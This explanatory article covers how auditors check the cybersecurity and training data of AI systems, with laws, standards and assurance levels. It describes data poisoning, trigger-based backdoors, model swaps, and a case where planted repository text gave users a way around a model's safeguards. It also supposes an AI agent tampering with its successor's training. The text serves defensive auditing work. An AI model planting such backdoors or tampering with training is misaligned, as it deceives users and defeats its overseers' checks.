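# Cybersecurity and training-data checks in the audit of AI systems

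## What an AI system audit examines

In an audit of an AI system, an independent auditor gathers evidence about the system and the organisation that builds or runs it, and compares that evidence with a stated claim or standard. In one of the best-known examples, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found racial bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites this case in explaining why calls for AI audits have grown.

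ProPublica was judging the program's output. An auditor can also examine the security of the computers, accounts and code that a developer uses to build and run a model, and the data from which the model learned. Findings about fairness or safety depend on both. If someone replaces a model after its safety test, the result describes a model that is no longer in use. The test may also fail to trigger hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model beforehand.

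A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The AI system is the model plus the software and hardware around it.

### Claim, criterion, evidence, finding

AI auditing takes much of its vocabulary from older kinds of auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of obtaining evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils a set of requirements.

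Suppose a developer claims that only twelve named engineers can copy its model's weights. The auditor compares the evidence with a requirement, called the criterion, which here might be the developer's own access policy but could also be a law, a contract or an industry standard. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and that the auditor can verify. The auditor might watch an administrator export the list of accounts with access to the storage, then read the log of who used them. The result of the comparison is called a finding. If the list has fourteen accounts, including two that belong to people who have left the company, the finding is a nonconformity, ISO's word for an unmet requirement. The auditor then draws a conclusion from all the findings together.

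ISO's definition does not treat a developer's claims separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that both verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its practices against standards. An accurate claim can describe a practice that violates a standard, as when a developer correctly states that twelve engineers have access but the standard allows five. A company that meets every standard can also make a false claim in its advertising.

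Audits vary in how independent they are. ISO distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from second-party audits by customers or other interested parties and third-party audits by certification bodies or regulators. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations seldom share the results. Even in an external audit, the organisation produces much of the evidence. According to ISC2, a membership body for cybersecurity professionals, system owners run the checks and keep the records, and auditors judge whether the checks happen consistently and to a defined standard. For example, a quarterly review of who has access is of little use if nobody removes the accounts it flags.

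People also use the word "audit" loosely for narrower activities, such as model evaluations. An evaluation measures some property of a model, for instance how often it gives correct medical answers or agrees to help with a cyberattack. An audit may include evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from one part examined in isolation. For example, a model can pass every test even though half the company has access to its weights.

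In a penetration test, testers have permission to try to break in as a criminal would, and they report the ways in that they found. An auditor can use their report as evidence, but a report with no successful break-ins shows only that this team did not get in, in the time it had and within the agreed limits. It does not show whether the developer keeps its promises about, for example, where the training data came from.

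A certification body issues a certificate after auditing an organisation against a fixed standard. The certificate usually gives the name of the standard, the scope and the dates, but none of the evidence. The scope deserves a close look because it can leave out the computers on which a developer trains its models.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to write down the conditions under which each conclusion holds. The level of assurance, meaning how far a reader should trust a conclusion on the day it appears, depends heavily on how much the developer let the auditor see.

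### One system from raw data to running service

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies at home and in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring. Four steps are enough for tracing attacks on the example used here, an imaginary assistant that writes computer code.

The first stage is data collection. The developer copies public code, web pages and licensed books onto its own storage and filters out what it does not want. A thief could take the licensed material, or the filtering rules, which would show an attacker what kind of text gets through. Somebody could also alter the data, either by editing a public page before the developer copies it, which requires no access to the developer's systems, or by changing the stored copy afterwards, which requires access. If somebody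 deletes the stored copy, the data is lost, perhaps for good, since the original pages may have changed.

Pretraining is the long first training run, in which the model learns general patterns from the collected text. The developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Someone who steals a late checkpoint has most of the finished product. An attacker could also alter the training code, including, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the random number generator and the outside software libraries the code relies on. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that crude changes to the weights are easier to catch. Random noise, for example, raises the model's error sharply above the values the developer logged at earlier checkpoints. An attacker who only wants to cause delay can introduce bugs or inefficiencies that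 slow the run.

Fine-tuning turns the general model into an assistant through a shorter round of training on chosen examples, often with human ratings of the model's answers. Most of these examples are private, so stealing or altering them usually requires inside access. User feedback is an exception. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax bad answers out of a model and give them a thumbs-up, hoping the developer will train on the ratings. They also think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data. If the examples are lost, the developer can't repeat the training or work out what went wrong in it.

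In deployment, the model runs on servers that answer customers' requests. Attackers can try to steal the weights or the customers' conversations, and some can extract information about the model or its training data by sending it queries. The tampering that concerns Banerjee and Aarne at this stage is a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones. A flood of traffic can take the service down, and so can what NIST calls an energy-latency attack, which requires only the ability to send queries.

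Most organisations that use AI see only the last of these steps. A bank that buys the coding assistant did not collect the data or train the model, so its auditor depends on what the supplier hands over. The NSA advises such buyers to obtain assurances from the developer about the data and its sources, and a certification that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Brundage and colleagues write instead about developers of frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. With enough access, an auditor at one of these developers can examine every step directly.

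### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group these losses under three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something, integrity means nobody has altered it without authorisation, and availability means authorised people can use it when they need it.

Whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters most depends on the asset. For text copied from the public web, integrity is the main concern and confidentiality hardly matters. Confidentiality is critical for the weights of a commercial model, because anyone who copies them has the product. Training code needs all three, because rivals would like to read it, a small change to it can alter the model, and the developer cannot train a successor without it. In the running service, confidentiality covers what customers type and what they receive, integrity means that the answers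 come from the model the developer approved, and availability means uptime.

Newcomers can misread the labels in technical reports. NIST notes that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to write "privacy" where security specialists write "confidentiality". It also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, so poisoning data to make a model useless counts as an attack on availability, even though the method is to alter data.

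Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received less attention than availability and confidentiality. Companies already work to prevent outages because they cost revenue, and the research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but integrity had no equivalent. Readers may discount this argument because Banerjee and Aarne were making a case for more work on integrity. Still, the commercial reasoning is sound, because a company notices an outage within minutes, while tampering can go unnoticed for as long as the model seems to work.

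### Why training data is a security matter

In conventional software, programmers write the instructions, and a reviewer can compare versions line by line. But a model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and according to the NSA guidance, anyone who can manipulate that data can manipulate the system's logic. A code review won't detect this manipulation because the code doesn't change.

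Data poisoning is adding or modifying examples in training data to change the trained model's behaviour. The attacker may want the model to get worse at everything or to fail in a single chosen case. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A coding assistant might write secure code until a certain variable name appears, and then introduce a security hole. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with the necessary access, by changing the weights or the training code.

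Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. The researcher had no access to DeepSeek's computers. Later experiments have measured how few planted documents such an attack needs.

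A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An auditor can compute the hash of a dataset and compare it with the one that the developer recorded at collection. A match shows that the contents have not changed since then.

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a given file. An intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash will pass a simple hash comparison, but cannot forge the signature without the key. The NSA recommends that organisations sign the original data, and that whoever revises it later sign the revision. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the original data was sound, so a developer may hash and sign data that was already poisoned when it was collected.

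### Four questions about data

Claims that data is "trusted" or "clean" tend to conflate four questions: whether its origin is known, whether it is unaltered, whether it is accurate and representative, and whether the developer obtained it lawfully.

Suppose a developer downloads the archive of a public medical forum, notes the address and date, and hashes the file. The developer then knows where the data came from and can show that nobody has changed the copy since. The posts may still be full of bad advice, or come mostly from young men, and the forum's terms may have forbidden the download. By contrast, a set of X-ray images from a data broker could have accurate labels and a valid licence but no record of which hospitals took the pictures.

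Even careful texts group different properties of data under one term. The NSA guidance uses the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which covers provenance and conformity with business rules as well as freedom from unexpected change. ISC2 groups origin, reliability and legitimacy under data lineage. An auditor who reads that a developer has "ensured the integrity" of its data therefore has to ask which of these properties the developer checked. The NSA guidance is clearer about content credentials, which are cryptographically protected notes on who made and edited a media file. It explains that they help a reader judge authenticity but do not by themselves establish that the content is true.

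Auditors need acquisition records to establish where training data came from, and hashes or signatures from an earlier date to tell whether it has been altered. Someone who knows the subject must sample the data and measure its accuracy. Checking that the data is lawful requires licences and legal analysis. Often auditors cannot establish even the data's origin. Verma and colleagues write that developers in the industry regard documenting their data as slow and optional, and that inaccuracies and poor labelling escape oversight particularly in data from outside vendors.

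An accuracy check of the training data can catch some poisoning by accident, because a false statement planted by an attacker may look the same and do the same damage as an honest mistake. Auditors cannot rely on the check to detect poisoning, however, because an attacker can also plant examples that are individually true or harmless.

### Who might attack

An auditor has to know whose tampering the evidence is supposed to rule out. If an administrator can edit a log, the log is decent evidence that an outsider did not tamper with the system, but very weak evidence that the administrator did not.

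Outside attackers without special access can reach public data and the model's public interface. They cannot control whether their poisoned text survives the developer's filters, so Banerjee and Aarne liken this kind of poisoning to "spray and pray". Banerjee and Aarne place terrorist groups in this category, since limited money and skill restrict these groups to crude attempts. They think ordinary criminals have little reason to tamper with a model, because theft and ransom pay better.

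Insiders already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Some act for a foreign intelligence service, others out of ideology or a grudge. Banerjee and Aarne focus particularly on executives, who can override security rules and influence the reviews that would expose them. Junior engineers are also a concern because they handle the data and the weights every day and attract less notice.

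Suppliers provide datasets, pretrained models and software libraries, and a supplier can be dishonest or the victim of an attack. A compromised model also passes its faults on to models that other people build on top of it.

States have money, skilled teams and knowledge of unpatched software flaws, and they can recruit insiders or compromise suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, and that they are deterred mainly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught.

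AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions on a computer by itself, are the newest potential threat to training data. Banerjee and Aarne worried that an agent with goals its developer never intended might tamper with the training of its successor. They noted that AI companies already use models in their own research, which would give an agent the opportunity. They thought the models of the time probably lacked the ability but might gain it in the near future. An auditor who asks for the list of accounts that can change training data therefore has reason to ask which of them AI agents can use.

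The table pairs each of the three security properties with evidence an auditor could request. Many entries follow from safeguards that the NSA, ISC2, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

| Property | Training data | Weights and code | Running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | List of accounts with read access; proof that stored copies are encrypted | Access lists for checkpoints and code; logs of copying and downloads | Record of who can read customers' conversations; results of attempts to extract training data through queries |
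| Integrity | Hashes from the day of collection; signed record of every later revision; suppliers' certifications | Signed checkpoints; history of code changes with the name of each approver | Hash of the model now running, for comparison with the approved version; log of configuration changes |
| Availability | Backup records and the result of a trial restoration | Location of spare checkpoints; reports on interrupted training runs | Uptime figures; incident reports; results of tests under heavy traffic |

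## The laws and standards auditors check against

Auditors take many of their criteria from laws and published standards, but the laws mostly use broad terms. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Somebody has to turn that word into requirements specific enough for an auditor to check whether a company meets them.

The Act's main security and data duties apply to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement, and those built into products like medical devices. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build on them. The imaginary coding assistant would not normally be a high-risk system, but the model underneath it would probably count as general-purpose.

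### How one clause becomes a finding

Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The systems also need measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks specific to AI, the first of which listed is data poisoning.

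Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, trained on past hiring decisions from its clients. A recruitment agency could profit by adding a few hundred fake records in which every applicant whose CV contained a certain phrase got the job, then putting that phrase in its own candidates' CVs.

The auditor first has to decide whether the clause covers this poisoning attack. Hiring is a high-risk use, and the company takes training data from outsiders, so it would struggle to argue that measures against poisoning are not "appropriate".

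The company can look for safeguards in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, known to specialists as prEN 18282. The draft has clauses on identifying vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then a part on data poisoning whose five headings match the five verbs in the law. To prevent poisoning, the company might let only one import program write to the dataset and have a second employee approve each batch. To detect it, a program could compare each batch with earlier ones and flag odd clusters of records. The company would also have to decide who can halt a training run, and how to remove bad records and retrain. "Control" is the least obvious of the five, but the matching heading for poisoned models reads "Control - Impact limitation", so a cap on the share of training data from any one client would probably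 qualify.

The auditor needs evidence that the safeguards work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes instructions for auditing companies that develop models in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). When auditors examine how a company develops its models, they are supposed to obtain a complete inventory, check it against the training logs, and only then draw a sample. The same method works for data. Suppose the import log lists 212 batches, but the training logs show that the run read 215. Three batches bypassed the import program, so a sample from the import log could never have included them. The auditor then picks 40 of the 212 logged batches, asks for their approvals, and finds that two are missing.

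Both results are nonconformities with the company's own rules. They do not establish whether the company would breach Article 15(5), which does not mention batches or approvals. To decide that, the auditor has to judge whether the remaining measures were still appropriate to the risk. The three stray batches probably matter more than the two missing signatures, because an attacker could have used the same route. Even a complete set of approvals would show only that somebody looked at the records, and the agency's invented applicants might have looked fine to that person.

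The clause's sentence on resilience refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers an executive who tampers with the company's own model. The later sentence on poisoning has no such limit. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, so an intruder who swaps the finished weights seems to fall under the general duty of resilience and not under that term.

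### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data governance, requires providers (companies that develop a system and put it on the market) to manage where their data comes from, how they collect, label and clean it, and how they look for bias. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the origin, accuracy and representativeness of training data. Article 15 covers tampering with the data, and whether the data is lawful depends largely on other laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. An auditor who works only from Article 10 could therefore approve a well-documented dataset that contains a backdoor.

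Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. According to the National Law Review, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with dates of their own, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

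The European Parliament and Council listed late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess compliance among the reasons for the delay. A company that commissions an audit against Article 10 or 15 today is preparing for a future duty, and the audit report should make that clear.

Independent auditors have a limited role under the EU AI Act because, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national authority. For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component. National authorities can investigate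 systems that are on the market.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, takes over supervision when the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and the administration of justice. It also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission must assign the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays. The applicant-ranking company would therefore be supervised by the AI Office if it had built its software on its own general-purpose model, and by a national authority if it had used another company's model.

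Some providers will be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The Omnibus treats a high-risk system as compliant with Article 15 on cybersecurity if it meets certain conditions in that act. One condition is that the provider's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so an auditor still has reason to ask about poisoning when a provider relies on the Cyber Resilience Act.

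### Rules for general-purpose models

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web-crawled material, user data and synthetic data. For crawled material, larger providers list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. This list may help a publisher learn whether a company copied its site, but the summary is of little use to an auditor looking for a poisoned page, because it doesn't list individual pages or the dates on which the company copied them.

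Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act explicitly mentions data poisoning in its rules for recruitment software but not in Article 55, which covers the most capable models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

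The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps define "adequate". Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers their safeguards should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. RAND's security levels also describe security by the attackers it should withstand, but in more detail. The Code's recommended measures mainly aim to prevent the theft of unreleased weights, but they also include checking training data for signs of tampering.

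An auditor can test a company's measures against its security goal. If that goal includes protection against insiders, a log that any senior engineer can edit is a finding. But the company chose the measures, within limits, and a modest goal can be easier to meet than an ambitious one. The Commission provides some check on this, because the amended Act requires it to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment.

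### Certifying a process and certifying a system

Many companies that build AI hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To earn one, a company has to identify its security risks, choose safeguards, assign responsibilities, and review the results. The certificate covers this management process rather than any particular model.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) does the same for the management of AI. Its list of safeguards includes a documented process for recording the provenance of data. A company can leave out safeguards if it justifies the omission, so the auditor should ask for the document that lists which ones apply. Suppose a company has a sound procedure for recording where data comes from, and an auditor confirms in a sample that employees follow it. The company can earn the certificate even if the records for one old dataset are incomplete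 and a supplier poisoned another. Certifying an AI system would mean examining its data, weights and behaviour against set requirements.

Process certificates still have some value, because no auditor can inspect everything and a company that assigns responsibility for its datasets is more likely to notice when one changes. But they are evidence of a company's practices, and a buyer who treats one as evidence about a model has misread it. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to collect existing certificates and then confirm that the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure were within the audit's scope.

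Europe has its own process standard, EN 18286, on quality management for companies that must comply with the AI Act. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists it among the published standards for 2026. In June, CEN listed it as not harmonised. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

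### Standards on AI security and data

The draft prEN 18282 is meant to give Article 15(5) such a standard. It applies to AI systems and not just to the management of a company. Besides the measures against poisoning, it has clauses on "poisoning resistance testing", acceptance criteria and documentation. The German standards body DIN, in its 2026 entry for the project, describes the draft as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, which an auditor of the applicant-ranking company currently lacks.

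The draft is not yet a standard, and its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as one. CEN's project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, in which national standards bodies and others comment on the text. Portail Qualité listed a companion draft on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, as still in development in November 2025. Meanwhile, auditors have to work out their own approach. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued guidance on assessing conformity for use until harmonised standards arrive, but describes it as non-binding.

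ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as European standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. It covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but excludes systems that academics build only for research. It refers to the AI Act only for information, and being a European standard does not by itself give it the legal advantage of a harmonised standard.

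The ETSI standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice from the UK government. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, gives examples of how to follow the code but leaves the question of how to verify compliance to standards bodies and the certification industry. ETSI has planned a separate specification for such assessments. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that this specification was still in development and that the UK would update its code to match the ETSI standard.

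In EN 304 223, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. They should record at least the source, such as the address of each web page, with the date and time. A company that omits these recommended details could arguably still meet the requirement by describing its source as "public web pages". Developers shall also release hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. They shall check and clean data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. They shall test every release for security, and should use independent testers. The standard does not prescribe a test for poisoning.

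The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards, is more detailed. Its June 2026 guidelines for auditing model developers contain fourteen steps on data provenance alone. Auditors verify, for instance, that records cover every transformation of the training data and that a version control system links each dataset to the models trained on it. The steps on poisoning cover validating data sources, limiting who can change a dataset, and having a response plan that addresses poisoning. The guidelines also call for signed weights and checkpoints, security tests that include poisoning, and independent audits at least once a year.

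In the United States, NIST publishes profiles that adapt its general security frameworks to particular fields. Its 2024 profile on secure software development for generative AI recommends tracking the provenance of training data where known, confirming the data's integrity before use and analysing it for signs of poisoning. NIST released a preliminary draft of a broader profile on cybersecurity and AI in December 2025. These documents are advice, as are the NSA's guidance on data security and the practices that NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in October 2026. They become binding when a contract or another rule refers to them.

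| Standard | Provenance records | Integrity checks | Poisoning tests | What an assessment covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No specific requirement for training data | General safeguards on access and change | No | Management process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented process for recording data provenance | No specific technical check | No | Management process |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | No separate clause | Measures to prevent and detect data and model poisoning | Yes | AI system |
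| ETSI EN 304 223 | Required for public data; address and date recommended | Version control; hashes for shared model components | Security tests required, with none specifically for poisoning | AI model or system; assessment method in a separate specification |
| AI Controls Matrix (Cloud Security Alliance) | Yes, including every transformation | Yes, with version control and change logs | Yes, within security testing | The developer's safeguards, partly through samples of models |
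| NIST profile for generative AI | Recommended where known | Recommended before use | Analysis of data recommended | No certificate |

### Duties in the United States

State laws impose most of the binding duties on frontier developers in the US. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also describe their use of outside assessors, but SB 53 does not require them to hire an auditor.

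SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to cover training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, but a developer can comply without checking whether anyone has tampered with the data.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California model, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Like California's law, it has no separate duty on the provenance or integrity of training data. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on auditing by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Whether these audits cover training data depends on their criteria.

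Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and its commitments are too general for an auditor to check training data against.

### The paperwork objection

Critics argue that compliance audits reward companies for producing documents. Synack makes this argument in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*: "Policies describe intent. Testing produces evidence." Synack sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

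*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal duty into actions that demonstrate compliance. One of its yes/no checks is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A company could truthfully answer yes even if its system failed the tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance's steps on poisoning have a similar weakness. Auditors verify that the company systematically looks for suspicious data and trains employees to recognise poisoning threats, but the steps set no limit on how many poisoned records a check may miss or how many good ones it may wrongly flag. A company could pass with a detector that misses nearly everything. The guidelines do ask auditors to use professional judgement, which helps if the auditor understands poisoning and is willing to fail a client that is paying for the audit.

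Standard-setters have responded partly by writing tests into the standards. The clauses on poisoning resistance and acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 could allow an auditor to fail a company for a poor test result, not just a missing document. How useful these tests are will depend on how demanding the final criteria are, and the timetable is a worry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case they leave the comments for the next version. A weak criterion could therefore still be published after a reviewer has pointed it out.

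Another response is to audit continuously. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing, and has published TS 104 008, a specification for automated, ongoing assessment. Continuous auditing helps keep conclusions from going out of date, but it does not improve a poor measure, such as checking only that a policy exists.

ETSI EN 304 223 gives a good reason for some paperwork. It requires developers to document public training data because any poisoning is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Suppose a researcher reports that someone planted malicious text on a public web page for two weeks in March. Only a developer who recorded the address and time of each download can find out within minutes whether it copied the page in those two weeks, however good its data policy is.

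## Auditor access and levels of assurance

A record of every download helps an auditor only if the developer shares it. An auditor with just a login to the coding assistant can find out whether it writes malware on request, but not whether the developer copied a poisoned page in March. On the second question, the auditor can only report what the developer said.

### What each kind of access can expose

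Black-box access lets an auditor query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and all the internals and can train the model further.

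Writers disagree about whether white-box access includes the training data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, includes both the data and the development documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it, and treats the time allowed as a third element. The second approach suits data auditors better, because a developer can hand over the weights without documenting where the data came from.

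If an auditor uses the public product to test the claim that a model cannot help anyone break into a bank, the results may reflect only the product's filters. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few results for reliable statistics. A version with the filters switched off and no training to refuse gives a better idea of what the model can do, and testing it still requires only black-box access. Access to word probabilities makes the measurements less noisy. With white-box access, the auditor can train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

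The auditor learns little about the company from any of this. If the developer says that it tested the version it released, the auditor needs the test logs to check. If it says that two people approve every change to the dataset, the auditor may find all the approvals on file but learn from an interview with an engineer that the second person approves every change without looking at it. The table gives examples for the coding assistant.

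| Access | A false claim it can expose | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "The assistant refuses to write malware" | A backdoor whose trigger the auditor does not know |
| Grey-box | "The model failed the hacking test because it can't hack" | How the developer trained the model, and on what |
| White-box | "Nobody could bring back the abilities we removed" | Who handled the weights before the auditor arrived |
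| Logs and records | "We published all our test results" | Events that nobody logged, and entries that somebody deleted |
| Staff | "Two people check every change to the data" | Whatever staff do not know or are afraid to mention |
| Training data | "We removed all customers' private code" | Files missing from the auditor's copy; poison that looks harmless |

The length of access also affects how much an evaluator can test. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. An evaluator with a month can design new tests, find the bugs in them and run them again.

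The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, is for models clearly more capable than their predecessors. They reserve AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. These levels are their own reading of the Code, and they cover evaluations of dangerous capabilities, not audits of data or security.

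### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rates how much confidence a reader can place in a whole audit. At higher levels the auditor takes less on trust, and at the highest level the auditor assumes the company may be lying.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests several versions of one system through a programming interface and can switch its safety filters on and off. The company supplies an organisation chart and written statements, and the auditor interviews key staff about who reports to whom. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor sees no training data and accepts the company's word if it says it removed all the unlicensed code. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not count as an audit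 under some standards in other industries.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that customers get the model the auditors tested. This work can reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not organised fraud.

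Auditors first get access to training data at AAL-2, in the form of subsets. They can use a subset to check whether the developer's filters removed what they were supposed to remove, but it is a poor way to find poisoned documents. If an attacker has planted 250 documents among ten million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. The odds are worse if the developer chooses the subset.

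At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to every model and access to the training data, and has the authority to examine any system or decision. The training logs come with cryptographic records, such as a "proof of training", which ties a finished model to a particular training run. Auditors also compare the work the company's chips did with the projects it declared, because a large gap could mean a secret training run. They still assume that their monitoring tools work and that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery.

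AAL-4 is meant for situations like an arms-control treaty, in which one side expects the other to cheat. Logs across the whole infrastructure are tamper-evident, meaning any later edit leaves a trace, and chips produce signed attestations of what they run. Several teams with no ties to one another inspect the data, the weights and the buildings, sometimes without notice. They also take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

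| Level | Duration | Access to training data | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | None; company's statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Subsets, and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The data itself, and logs with cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
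| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The data, with tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment starting soon, and they attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

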